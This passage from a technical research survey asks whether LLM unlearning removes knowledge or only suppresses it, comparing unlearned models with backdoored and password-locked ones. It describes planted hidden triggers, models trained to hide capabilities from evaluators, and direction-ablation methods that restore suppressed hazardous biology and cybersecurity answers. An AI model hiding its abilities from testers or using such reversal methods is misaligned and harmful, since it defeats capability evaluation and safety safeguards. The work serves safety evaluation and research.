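The paper uses "backdoor" to mean that training has inadvertently tied forget-set content to a random target, not that the model has gained a new malicious capability. But it is inconsistent about what the trigger does. In the formalism, a forget-set word turns an ability off. In the explanation of the noise remedy, inserting such words is a possible way to recover the forgotten knowledge, and noise makes this recovery less reliable. The formalism supports only the first account, because nothing in the equations pairs a forget-set word with a correct answer.

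The label "backdoored" is still useful if it leads us to expect things that "fine-tuned" doesn't. The trigger word "Brindlewick" causes misfiling wherever it appears, whatever the rest of the message is about. Good refusal training instead aims to make a model sensitive to context, so that it refuses to help with a poisoning but will discuss one in a detective novel. Someone who calls an unlearned model backdoored is therefore predicting that crude cues trigger the suppression and that the suppression mechanism is separate from the knowledge it blocks. If both are true, techniques for finding and disabling backdoors may also work on unlearning.

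### Forget-set content as a signal

Some of the best evidence for a gate comes from methods that weren't designed to build one. In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) divided TOFU's questions about fictional authors into three groups. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two of the groups, then used gradient difference or NPO to make the models unlearn one of them. The models never saw the third group.

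Before unlearning, the models' activity looked similar on all three groups of questions, as expected for questions of the same kind. After unlearning, the activity on forget questions moved far away from both of the other groups. A two-dimensional plot like this one emphasises whatever varies most, but the result is hard to reconcile with unlearning having the same effect as retraining without the forget set. A model retrained that way would have no basis for distinguishing the forget authors from other authors absent from its training data, so it should process questions about both in much the same way.

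The team also compared how clearly the forget and retain groups separated with how much of the forgotten answers each model still reproduced. Mistral trained with gradient difference had the clearest separation and reproduced the least, while Llama trained with NPO had the weakest separation and reproduced the most. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only four combinations of model and method, and heavier training could have caused both the clearer separation and the lower reproduction.

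Another experiment put forget questions and ordinary questions in the same prompt. One prompt asked where the Eiffel Tower is and then who wrote an invented book, *Watermelon on the Moon*. The forget question shifted the activity for the whole prompt towards the forget cluster, and the models answered the ordinary questions worse than before. Ren, Dai and colleagues conclude that forget-set content acts as an "unlearning signal" for these models.

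The survey *SoK*, by Ren, Xing and colleagues, relates this idea to the gradient-ascent loss, which in effect increases the error of the output when the forget text is in the prompt. The loss acts on every token of the answer, including harmless phrases such as "the author of". The survey cites a finding that unlearning does less collateral damage when the retain questions share the sentence structure of the forget questions. A plausible reason is that the retain loss repairs the common phrases but doesn't oppose the forget loss on distinctive words, such as a book's title, which would then become the signal for suppression.

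Thaker and colleagues found an exception when they paired a question about a forget author with one about a retain author and scored only the answer to the retain question. A model unlearned by preference training, which answered retain questions well on their own, tended to refuse the whole prompt. A model unlearned by gradient ascent scored about the same whether the retain question was paired or alone, although its answers were worse to begin with. The two methods that Ren, Dai and colleagues tested use retain data, whereas plain gradient ascent doesn't. That would explain the difference if models learn to separate the forget and retain sets from the retain loss, but nobody has compared the methods directly enough to settle this.

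Even a clear signal is evidence only of a gate. Activity that marks a question as belonging to the forget set doesn't prove that the answer is still stored, because a model could still detect such questions after losing the answers.

Ren, Dai and colleagues went on to build a method, GRUN, in which the off-switch is explicit. It freezes the original weights and changes the activity h at the last token of the prompt, in three of the later layers, to

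h′ = h + g(h) · φ(h)

where φ is a trained correction and g is a gate between 0 and 1. Training pushes g towards 1 on forget data and towards 0 on retain data. Like GUARD-IT, GRUN shows that a gate and a block are enough to pass as unlearning. Whether NPO produces anything so tidy inside the original weights is a separate question.

### Models locked with a password

The clearest example of a lock comes from research on testing for dangerous abilities that a model may have but that ordinary prompts don't reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models to see whether testers could find them. They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't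 supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French-English dictionary.

For their programming experiments, the team first trained Deepseek-7B-Coder on solutions by GPT-4, which gave them a strong programmer. They then trained Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate it. The imitation was poor, as they intended. Finally they went back to the original Deepseek model and trained it on two kinds of example:

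- a problem x by itself, with an answer from the weak programmer;
- the same kind of problem between two copies of the password, pwd + x + pwd, with an answer from the strong programmer.

The resulting 7-billion-parameter model programmed about as well as a 1-billion-parameter model unless it was given the password. The weak answers it imitated were real attempts at the problems, so its own answers still look like real attempts when it is locked. RMU, by contrast, can leave a model producing nonsense.

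Problems with and without the password come from the same distribution, so only the password indicates which answer the training rewards. In unlearning, the forget and retain sets differ only in content. A password-locked model is also trained directly in the ability it hides, whereas standard unlearning never pairs a forget-set question with its correct answer, so nothing in that training favors creating a key. If an unusual prompt does bring out an old answer, it is more likely that the gate missed the question or the prompt counteracted the block than that the prompt is a key. The distinction matters for predicting which other prompts will work.

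Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forgetting to Forget* that a developer can deliberately plant a hidden trigger during unlearning. The model then passes ordinary tests of forgetting, but the trigger brings the old answers back.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that their password-locked models resemble backdoored ones, since a trigger controls the behaviour of both. But a backdoor trigger usually releases behaviour that developers want to prevent, while the password releases an ability that testers want to find. Further training also unlocked their models fairly easily, often with a handful of good demonstrations. They warn that a password-locked model may have learned a simple if-then rule, while abilities hidden for other reasons could depend on context in more complicated ways. They also warn that the strong behaviour may be unusually easy to bring back because it was itself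 a training target. Both warnings apply to unlearning, where the hidden knowledge may be a fact the model picked up incidentally during its original training.

### Four inputs

Suppose a model has learned about an invented novelist, Ilse Marwick, whose first book, *The Salt Ledger*, is about a bankrupt herring merchant. Developers then use unlearning to try to remove everything the model knows about her. The table gives the answers to expect if unlearning added a crude off-switch in front of intact knowledge, if it added a lock on knowledge about Marwick, and if the model had never read about her.

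| Input | Off-switch | Lock, without the key | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Right | Right | Right |
| What was Ilse Marwick's first novel? | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*: Shakespeare, Marlowe, Jonson or Ilse Marwick? | Often wrong | Right | Right |
| Which first novel is about a bankrupt herring merchant? | Often right | Wrong | Wrong |

Standard benchmarks use questions like the first two, which don't separate the three cases. Thaker and colleagues make the general point that when a benchmark's forget and retain questions have nothing in common, a method can score well by acting as a classifier that tells them apart.

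Their experiments include a version of the third question. They replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", excluding questions where it might have been correct. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions fell to nearly random, while the original model generally did better than on the unmodified versions, perhaps because the new option was easy to rule out. The change hadn't made the questions harder, so the weakness came from unlearning. For the TOFU pairs, they also compared against a model never trained on the forget authors. In their example, that model made up an answer about the forget author and named the retain author correctly, which is the pattern in the last column.

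A wrong answer to the third question shows that there is a gate, but not whether the knowledge is still stored. If the model names *The Salt Ledger* in answer to the fourth, the knowledge survived, but if it doesn't, the knowledge may be gone or the gate may have detected the subject anyway. A gate inside the network responds to the model's internal activity, so leaving out Marwick's name won't help if the model has already identified Marwick as the subject. A question that omits the name should therefore get past an early gate more easily than a late one, which is one reason it matters where in the network suppression happens.

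The locked model and the model that never learned the material give identical answers to all four questions, and more questions of the same sort wouldn't help tell them apart. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may always be a prompt that nobody has tried. To distinguish the two models, a tester needs the key or some way to intervene in the model, and intervening carries the usual risk of teaching it the answer.

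On the rival account of unlearning, training also destroys some of the facts behind the gate. If that were true, the model would get the third question wrong and would fail some disguised questions no matter how they were disguised.

### A topic is not a rare string

Researchers usually give backdoors triggers that ordinary text won't contain. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), for example, uses eight backdoors, each with three random words as its trigger and a specific payload, such as switching to French or writing "MY NAME IS BOB". A gate for such a string can be very narrow without impairing the model's other behavior.

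The trigger in unlearning is typically a whole subject, and subjects overlap. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, close to guessing, even though MMLU is supposed to measure what the model retains. It is unclear how much of that fall counts as an error because, as Thaker and colleagues observe, successful unlearning should also lower scores on retain questions that depend on the forget data. A trigger made of random words is either in the prompt or not, but nobody has drawn an exact border between virology and biosecurity, so there is no exact answer to when the gate should act.

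Another difference is that a developer who unlearns hazardous biology normally discloses it, while someone who plants a backdoor hides it. Anyone can trigger the block by asking a biology question, but it remains uncertain whether the model still has the knowledge. Methods that reconstruct an unknown trigger are therefore of little use on an unlearned model, though methods that disable a known trigger could be very useful. If a key has been deliberately planted in the model, however, a tester would have to approach it like any other backdoor.

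### What the comparison predicts

If unlearning leaves knowledge intact and adds a mechanism that suppresses it, researchers should be able to find the layers where that mechanism acts. They should also be able to recover the forgotten facts by disabling it, without giving the model any of the answers.

The stronger claim, that an unlearned model is a kind of backdoored model, also requires the two to match internally. Detecting the trigger and producing the payload should involve similar parts of the network, and removing a single direction or a small group of weights should work about equally well on both. Password-locked models are a useful comparison because researchers know that the hidden ability is present. If unlearned models differ internally from both backdoored and locked models, the resemblance is only in their behaviour.

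A gate that relies on crude cues should make two kinds of error. It should block correct answers to harmless questions that contain a forget-set word, and allow correct answers to forget-set questions that don't. A model that had lost the material would show neither error. Adding harmless uses of forget-set words to the retain set should reduce the first kind, but may increase the second because the gate would have fewer cues to use.

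Further training on unrelated text is another way to test the comparison. If the parallel holds and this training brings unlearned knowledge back, it should also weaken backdoors. If the knowledge returns but backdoors persist, unlearning and backdoors differ in durability, the property that matters most to anyone relying on unlearning to last.

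## Is suppression carried out in the last layers?

The claim that suppression happens late in the network comes from Hong and colleagues, who concluded that unlearning leaves a model's stored facts intact and mainly changes how strongly the last feed-forward layers retrieve them. If so, researchers can look for the suppression mechanism in those layers and compare it with backdoors. Later experiments support part of this account for some unlearning methods, but they also show that the original test can't determine where the suppression begins.

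### Restoring parts of the original model

Hong and colleagues ran their repair experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, which have 32 layers each. They chose ten well-known concepts per model, such as Harry Potter and Star Wars for Llama, and eBay and diabetes for OLMo. For each concept they collected 6,000 passages from OLMo's training data or from a public replica of Llama's, so that unlearning would act on the kind of text the model had learned the concept from. They then unlearned the concepts with DPO or gradient difference and asked ten questions about each concept that the original models could answer.

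They then restored the coefficients, the value vectors or the attention output, five layers at a time. Their Knowledge Recovery Score, averaged over 30 generated tokens per question, is near 1 when the restored model behaves like the original.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, and the score stayed below 0.001 at every depth in both models. Restoring the attention output in the middle or later layers raised the score above 0.3. Restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more. Restoring both the coefficients and the attention output raised it to a peak above 0.9.

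These repairs can affect one another, because restored attention output changes the coefficients that later layers compute. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment while holding the other parts at their unlearned values. Restoring attention output alone now reached only about 0.08 on Llama and 0.2 on OLMo, but restoring the coefficients of the last three layers still reached 0.8 or more. The team took this as evidence that those coefficients produce most of the unlearning effect.

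The value-vector result is weaker evidence than it looks. If unlearning has pushed a coefficient close to zero, restoring the matching value vector changes little, whether or not training damaged it.

The coefficient result gives more information about the value vectors, because that repair multiplies the unlearned model's own value vectors by the original model's coefficients. The output comes close to the original's, so the value vectors in those layers must still work. But a value vector near the output may only make a word like "Rowling" more likely, which is useful in many contexts. Part of knowing the fact is activating that vector in response to the right question, and in this experiment the original model's coefficients determined that activation.

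The score also compares predictions over the whole vocabulary, so some of the recovery may come from restoring the original model's phrasing rather than the fact.

### Copied activity can carry the answer

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much information a single copied vector can carry. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors and another on all but the 5% to be forgotten. They gave both models a question about an author in that 5%, along with the answer so far. They then copied the first model's residual stream at the last token position into the second model at the same layer, and let the second model finish the computation.

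On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because much of an answer is ordinary wording. With the copied vector, it predicted 100%, though it had never seen the facts. Copying at the last layer is guaranteed to work, since only the output step remains. But Kim and colleagues found that the answer was already complete at an intermediate layer, and that the earliest layer from which copying reliably worked varied widely between tokens.

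Hong and colleagues copied coefficients instead of the whole stream, but the same objection applies. The original model computed its late coefficients from a stream that probably already contained the answer, so copying them could restore the answer even if unlearning had destroyed the fact in earlier layers. Copying the same coefficients into a control model that never had the knowledge would test this.

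### Copying from the unlearned model into the original

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the unlearned model into the original to test whether the original can still use them to produce the answer. They use this test to compute an Unlearning Depth Score, which also requires a third model, retrained without the forget set.

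Lee and colleagues give the original, retrained and unlearned models the same question and correct answer, and measure the log-probability that the original model assigns to the key words of the answer, such as a name or a literary genre. They first copy the retrained model's residual stream into the original, one layer at a time, at the positions that predict those words. The drop in log-probability for layer l, averaged over the tokens, is Δ_ret(l). It measures how much the original relies at that layer on information that the retrained model lacks. They then do the same with the unlearned model's residual stream and call the drop Δ_unl(l).

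The baseline is necessary because the copying leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The original's later layers can look back at the question and retrieve some of the answer again, which makes the drop smaller. Since this happens with both source models, comparing the two drops allows for it. The erasure ratio at each layer is

r(l) = Δ_unl(l) / Δ_ret(l), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

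and the score for one question is the weighted average

score = Σ Δ_ret(l) · r(l) / Σ Δ_ret(l)

The sums include only layers where Δ_ret(l) exceeds 0.05, and the model's score is the average over questions. The score is 0 if the model's activity still carries all the knowledge, and 1 if its activity is as uninformative as the retrained model's.

Lee and colleagues give an example from a 16-layer Llama model with 1 billion parameters, unlearned with the DPO form of refusal training. The answer to be forgotten is "historical fiction". The table shows every second layer from 7 to 15, the last layer, counting from 0.

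| Layer | Drop with retrained model's activity | Drop with unlearned model's activity | Erasure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

For these five layers, the weighted average is

(0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436) / (0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713) = 0.862 / 4.249 ≈ 0.20

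With the layers in between, the published score is 0.209, so most of the knowledge was still available.

The last row shows a drop of 0.436 after layer 15. Only the output step remains at that point, so this should be close to the drop in the unlearned model's own predictions. Since e^(−0.436) is about 0.65, that model still gave the answer tokens roughly 65% of their original probability on average, so its last layers had barely suppressed the phrase. The model probably avoids the answer by beginning with a refusal, which this test bypasses by supplying the start of the correct answer.

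The same example shows that reading activity directly can mislead. The logit lens, which applies a model's output step to activity from an earlier layer, gave an erasure score of 0.801 and indicated complete erasure in layers 7 to 13. The knowledge was still there, in a form that the original model's later layers could decode but the output step could not.

### Scores by method

Lee and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 10% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset as the forget set, and varied the settings to produce 150 models. The table gives the score of each method's best version, chosen by other measures of forgetting, privacy and usefulness.

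| Method | What the forget loss trains | Unlearning Depth Score |
|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Ordinary training on "I don't know" answers | 0.251 |
| Gradient difference | Lower probability for the forget text | 0.515 |
| NPO | The same, with steps that shrink as the text becomes improbable | 0.619 |
| RMU | Activity that matches a random vector | 0.667 |
| IdkDPO | Preference for a refusal over the true answer | 0.686 |
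| SimNPO | NPO without the reference model, adjusted for answer length | 0.739 |
| AltPO | Preference for a made-up answer over the true one | 0.816 |
| UNDIAL | Imitation of the original's predictions, with the true token's score lowered | 0.871 |

To calibrate the score, the team compared 30 models trained on the forget authors with 30 that weren't. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971, and the best threshold was 0.77. By that threshold, only AltPO and UNDIAL appear to remove the knowledge. UNDIAL's result is doubtful, because it behaved very differently from the retrained model in tests of whether an attacker could detect the forgotten training data, scoring 0.091 where 1 is a perfect match. The erasure ratio is capped, so a model that overshoots the retrained one in this way can still get a perfect score.

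Scores in the middle of the range are hard to interpret. If unlearning left everything up to layer 11 intact in the five-layer example above but blocked the answer completely from layer 13 onwards, the score would be (1.299 + 1.713) / 4.249, or about 0.71. A model with 71% erasure at every layer would get the same score. NPO's 0.619 and RMU's 0.667 could therefore reflect either a late block or partial removal. The ratios for individual layers would distinguish the two, because a late block should produce a sudden jump from near 0 to near 1.

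If an early gate kept the model from retrieving a fact at all, later activations would not contain it, and the score would be close to 1 even if the weights that store it were intact. A high score may therefore only mean that the model didn't retrieve the fact for that question, though a low score is still good evidence that the knowledge has survived.

Scores also vary around the average by type of question. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while questions about names, book titles and other details all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so training on it alters only the output.

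All the unlearned models in the study have 1 billion parameters, and all the data come from TOFU. The team also checked the score's scale on larger models by retraining them on part of the forget set. Models retrained without half of it scored 0.496 at 1 billion parameters, 0.482 at 3 billion and 0.455 at 8 billion, all close to the expected 0.5.

### Neurons that raise or lower the answer's probability

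Yang and colleagues looked for suppression without copying anything between models. They estimated the influence of each neuron on the probability P of the correct answer as

A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and ∂P/∂h is the rate at which P changes with it. If h is 2 and P rises by 0.1 for each unit of h, the influence is +0.2. A negative value means that the neuron is holding the answer down. A "neuron" here is any single number in the output of an attention or feed-forward module.

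Yang and colleagues argue that removal should mainly shrink positive influences, while suppression should mainly strengthen negative ones. For each neuron, they took the largest positive and negative influences over the tokens of a question, averaged these over the forget set, and compared the averages before and after unlearning. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 unlearned facts about celebrities, negative influence generally grew more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

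The measure is first-order, meaning that it uses only the slope of P at the current activation. This could produce the same pattern without any new inhibitor. Suppose P is a logistic function of a total score, and a neuron contributes an amount c to that score. Its influence is then

A = c · P(1 − P)

Every neuron's influence includes the same factor, P(1 − P). If P falls from 0.95 to 0.5, this factor rises from 0.0475 to 0.25. The influence of a neuron with c = 2 goes from 0.095 to 0.5, and that of a neuron with c = −1 goes from −0.0475 to −0.25. Neither neuron has changed, but negative influence appears to have grown and positive influence has not shrunk. If P falls to 0.01 instead, both influences shrink, and unlearning appears to have partly erased the first neuron.

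Yang and colleagues found that positive influences rose along with negative ones after unlearning with gradient difference. They interpret this as competition between neurons that support the answer and neurons that inhibit it, but a change in the shared slope could also contribute. A better reason to take the measure seriously is that when they penalized the growth of negative influence, the models withstood retraining better in most of their tests.

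They also applied the logit lens to a model unlearned with gradient difference, to test whether each layer favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one. A model without the knowledge should choose correctly about half the time. This one did so only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, the last ten of its 28. Scoring so far below chance requires some information about which answer is correct. That information could be the original fact, but unlearning might also have taught the model which answer to avoid.

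### Names the model still recognises

A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used one to test whether an unlearned model still recognises the person it was supposed to forget. They scored each feature by

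(share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature active for 70% of famous names and 10% of invented ones scores 0.6, which makes it a "known" feature. Features with strongly negative scores are "unknown" features. If a model had never read about Stephen King, his name should activate the "unknown" features and leave most of the "known" ones inactive.

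Yamashita and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people. They tested three versions of gradient ascent, training on passages about the person, on the full name, or on the name's last token, and stopping when the model failed every forget question or after 200 rounds of training. All three versions weakened the "known" features to some degree but did not strengthen the "unknown" ones, so the name's internal representation changed without becoming like that of a stranger's name.

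They also applied the logit lens to the activations at the last token of the person's name and measured what share of the top 50 words occur in passages about that person. Gradient ascent left this share almost unchanged. Their own method, which trains the two kinds of feature directly, lowered it substantially in the middle and later layers, so the measure can detect a change.

Gradient ascent often ruins a model when taken this far, and an autoencoder made for the original model may represent a damaged model's activity inaccurately. The word count is more convincing because the logit lens tends to miss knowledge that is still present, as in the "historical fiction" example, and that error can't explain why the associated words remained. But a model can still associate an author's name with "horror" and "novel" without retaining any particular fact about the author.

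*Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports that most approximate unlearning methods leave recoverable information in intermediate layers even when output tests indicate success. For gradient ascent in Llama, this would mean that much of the suppression happens after the model has recognised the name, while it assembles an answer, though not necessarily in the last two or three layers.

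### Which methods act late

The case for late suppression is strongest for gradient difference. Besides the repair experiments, Yang and colleagues found that positive influence fell only in the last layers of their Llama model. But the inhibiting neurons were mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine the earlier tokens that each position reads from. Yang and colleagues suggest that these neurons cut the connections between tokens.

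This can be consistent with the late coefficients being important. If attention no longer combines the subject and the question, the late feed-forward layers don't receive the input that activates them, so their coefficients fall even if their own weights are unchanged. The experiments by Hong and colleagues fit this explanation. Restoring the attention output raised the score above 0.3 when later coefficients could change, but raised it much less when the team held them fixed. The suppression may therefore be most visible in the late coefficients but partly caused earlier in the model.

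Changes in the weights also suggest that suppression is carried out in the last layers. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, unlearning changes the attention weights more in later layers. Yet *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that training only the last two layers unlearned poorly, despite the large gradients there. So the last layers may change the most, but changing them alone may not be enough.

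The evidence for NPO is less direct because Hong and colleagues didn't include it in their repair experiments. An example from Kim and colleagues suggests that NPO blocks the answer close to the output. When asked for the name of an invented geology author, Hina Ameen, their NPO model answered "HinaAmeen" and their gradient-difference model answered "Hinaameer Ameen". Kim and colleagues explain that these methods lower the probability of the exact tokens in the original answer, so a small change at the start can lead the model back to the same information.

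It is harder to tell which layers carry out the suppression when DPO is used with a refusal as the preferred answer. The repair experiments suggest that the late coefficients are involved, but in the "historical fiction" example most of the suppression disappeared once the model had the beginning of the correct answer. At least in that model, unlearning seems to have affected whether the model starts to answer more than its knowledge of the fact.

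RMU doesn't fit the late-layer account, because it trains only its target layer and the two before it. Yang and colleagues used layer 7 of a 28-layer model, a typical early-to-middle choice, although Lee and colleagues also tried the last layer of their 16-layer model. With an early target, the weights in all later layers are unchanged, so the late layers can't contain the suppression mechanism and only receive activity that RMU has already disrupted.

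Their coefficients would still differ from the original model's on forget questions. Copying the original coefficients into the last layers could bring back some of the answer, even though those layers never changed. A high recovery score means that a repair works at that point, but the damage may have occurred many layers earlier. RMU allows a more direct test, because much of its disruption lies along a single direction that an experimenter can delete.

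## Can suppression be undone by removing one direction?

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, tested whether deleting the main direction of RMU's disturbance brings the answers back. They gave a handful of hazardous prompts to Zephyr-7B and to the copy that Li and colleagues had unlearned in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the two models' activations at the last token. The activations began to differ sharply at the start of layer 8, where RMU sets its target, and the unlearned model's activation vector became much longer there. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU mostly works by adding a long "junk" vector to the residual stream whenever the topic is hazardous, which leaves the model incoherent.

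To find the vector's direction, the researchers averaged each model's activity over the same hazardous prompts and subtracted one average from the other. They deleted two directions from the residual stream throughout the network, because biology and cybersecurity each had their own. Before the deletion, the unlearned model answered hazardous questions with line breaks and stray words. Afterward, it wrote normal sentences again, though they weren't always right. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, the original model named one, but the repaired model replied that none was known.

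On the WMDP benchmark, the ablation closed about 71% of the gap between the original and unlearned models on biology and about 45% on cybersecurity. The table applies those percentages to the accuracies Li and colleagues published.

| Questions | Original | After RMU | After ablation (estimate) | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 54.3% | 9.4 points |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 35.3% | 8.7 points |

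Both topics end up about nine points short. The shares differ so much because the cybersecurity gap was only half as wide as the other topic's to begin with.

### How one vector can hide an answer

Each layer of a model like Zephyr rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it, so a long added vector can be disruptive even if it changes nothing else. Suppose the stream has only three numbers and holds (3, 4, 0), where the 3 and the 4 represent the question and whatever the model has retrieved so far. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.60, 0.80, 0). If RMU adds 45 along the third axis, the stream becomes (3, 4, 45), with a length of about 45.3, and rescaling gives

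(0.07, 0.09, 0.99)

The first number has fallen from 0.60 to 0.07, although the 3 is still in the stream. Later layers receive the useful information at about a ninth of its normal strength, alongside a large meaningless signal. Deleting the third axis restores the stream to (3, 4, 0) and the first number to 0.60.

The example leaves out part of RMU's loss, which pushes the activity towards the target c·u and so also penalises the 3 and the 4. If the target were (0, 0, 45), a perfect fit would give every hazardous prompt the same vector. Deleting the third axis would then leave (0, 0, 0), with nothing to recover at that layer. Later layers might still store the facts, but the stream would no longer contain the question.

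Training probably stops short of a perfect fit because adding a single vector removes most of the loss. The squared distance to the target starts at 3² + 4² + 45² = 2,050, and adding the 45 reduces it to 25. That is almost 99% of the possible reduction, achieved without erasing anything. Erasing the 3 and the 4 would achieve the rest, but this is presumably harder to learn, because those numbers differ from prompt to prompt while the same added vector works for all of them.

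### Why this is stronger evidence than copied activity

Activity copied from the original model may contain the answers, but ablation deletes the same direction for every question. The information that distinguishes one question's right answer from another's must therefore come from the unlearned model. A push that is the same for every question could at most favour one letter, which would score about 25%.

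Arditi and Chughtai's result is largely unaffected by Feng and colleagues' objection that some recovery tests put new information into the model. A vector of several thousand numbers could in principle encode hundreds of answers, but Arditi and Chughtai computed theirs by averaging activity over a few prompts, without searching for a vector that raised the score.

However, some of the 23 points regained on biology probably reflect ordinary competence rather than recovered hazardous knowledge. The junk vector disrupts everything the model does with a hazardous prompt, including its use of general biology and its ability to rule out implausible options. A model that had never read the forget set would still have those abilities and would probably score above 25%. Measuring how many of the 23 points come from ordinary competence would require a version of Zephyr trained without the forget set.

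### The accuracy that doesn't return

Arditi and Chughtai call the unlearning that ablation reverses "shallow" and the rest "deep", and they treat both as real effects of RMU. On cybersecurity, ablation recovers 7.1 points and leaves 8.7 unrecovered.

They suggest that the remainder comes from repurposed neurons. The RMU code changes only the value vectors in the feed-forward layers, not the keys. A neuron that responded to hazardous biology before unlearning still responds to it, but now writes junk to the residual stream. If this is right, RMU doesn't need to build a gate, because the model already has neurons that detect the topic. Hong and colleagues reported the reverse for DPO and gradient difference, where the coefficients in the late layers changed and the value vectors still worked.

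A repurposed neuron may or may not keep its old contribution. Let v be its old value vector and d the junk direction, and assume for simplicity that the two are perpendicular. The new value vector is roughly

v′ = a·v + b·d

Deleting d leaves a·v. If training only added d, a is 1 and deleting d restores the neuron completely. If a is 0.3, the neuron has lost 70% of its old contribution, and no deletion can restore it. Training on RMU's forget loss tends to shrink a, because v keeps the activity away from the target. Training on the retain loss tends to preserve v if the neuron is also active on ordinary text. Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary experiments to test their explanation were inconclusive.

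There is now good evidence that most of the remaining loss in biology accuracy is also due to suppression. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the same RMU model, which scored 29.9% on the biology questions in their setup, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Deleting a single direction raised accuracy to 54.2%, almost exactly the estimate above. Deleting a different direction at each layer raised it to 64.7%, only about four questions above the original score, so the recovery was complete as measured by this benchmark.

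A possible reason is that the disturbance doesn't lie entirely along the first direction, and the rest of it changes direction as it passes through later layers. Using one vector per layer could introduce more new information than using a single vector, but each vector is still the same for every question. Complete recovery also implies that the repurposed neurons either still contribute most of what they did before or weren't essential for answering these questions.

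The cybersecurity remainder is still unexplained. Łucki and colleagues focus on biology because the smaller cybersecurity gap makes those results more volatile.

### A replication on a smaller model

*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a post based on an undergraduate thesis, describes an informal replication on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. It reports that deleting one direction closed 74.2% of the biology gap and 65.8% of the cybersecurity gap. (The published accuracies give about 75% and 66%.) The deleted direction was the average of two similar directions, one found with biology prompts and the other with cybersecurity prompts.

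| Gemma-2-2B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 34.9% | 49.7% |
| After RMU | 25.6% | 26.8% | 43.4% |
| Shared direction deleted | 50.6% | 32.2% | 47.3% |
| Biology direction deleted | 50.4% | 29.5% | 47.3% |
| Cybersecurity direction deleted | 48.4% | 33.8% | 47.1% |
| Random direction deleted | 25.2% | 26.7% | 43.7% |

The cybersecurity percentage comes from a gap of only eight points, so it is much less certain than the biology one. The row for the cybersecurity direction is the most informative, because removing that direction restored nearly 23 of the 33 points lost on biology. The direction was computed from averages over cybersecurity prompts, which are very unlikely to supply answers about pathogens, so those answers must have been in the unlearned model.

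Removing a random direction is a weaker control than it appears. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction contains almost none of the model's activity, so removing it hardly changes anything. The control does rule out the possibility that the procedure itself raises scores.

RMU lowered this model's MMLU score by 6.4 points, and deleting the shared direction restored 4.0 of them. So more than half of the damage to other knowledge came from suppression that also affected ordinary questions, and the model still had that knowledge.

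duahaulaplanh also used a sparse autoencoder to look for the features that produce the junk direction, by computing which changes in an earlier layer would strengthen it most. In the original model these were generic features, with labels such as "statistical terms". In the unlearned model they included features for infectious diseases and medical imaging. This supports the idea that RMU uses the model's existing knowledge of a topic as its gate, though it is a single small model and the labels are only summaries of what activates each feature.

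Some biology features were still prominent after the ablation. Deleting the strongest of them raised biology accuracy by another 1.1 points, or about 14 questions, which is too little to explain the remainder.

### Methods without a common target

RMU gives all the forget text on a topic the same target, so a single shared vector is an easy solution, whereas NPO has no such target. Łucki and colleagues trained one Zephyr model with NPO and a retain loss. As an example of ordinary safety training, they trained another with DPO, using refusals as the preferred answers.

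Deleting one direction per layer closed a little over 60% of the biology gap for DPO and about 45% for NPO, compared with all of it for RMU. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, which also held up better than DPO and RMU in most of their other tests. But the ablation also lowered the NPO model's MMLU accuracy from 52.1% to 45.6%, while RMU's stayed at about 57%. Deleting the NPO model's directions evidently removed something useful as well, and an ablation that does this kind of damage will underestimate how much the model still knows.

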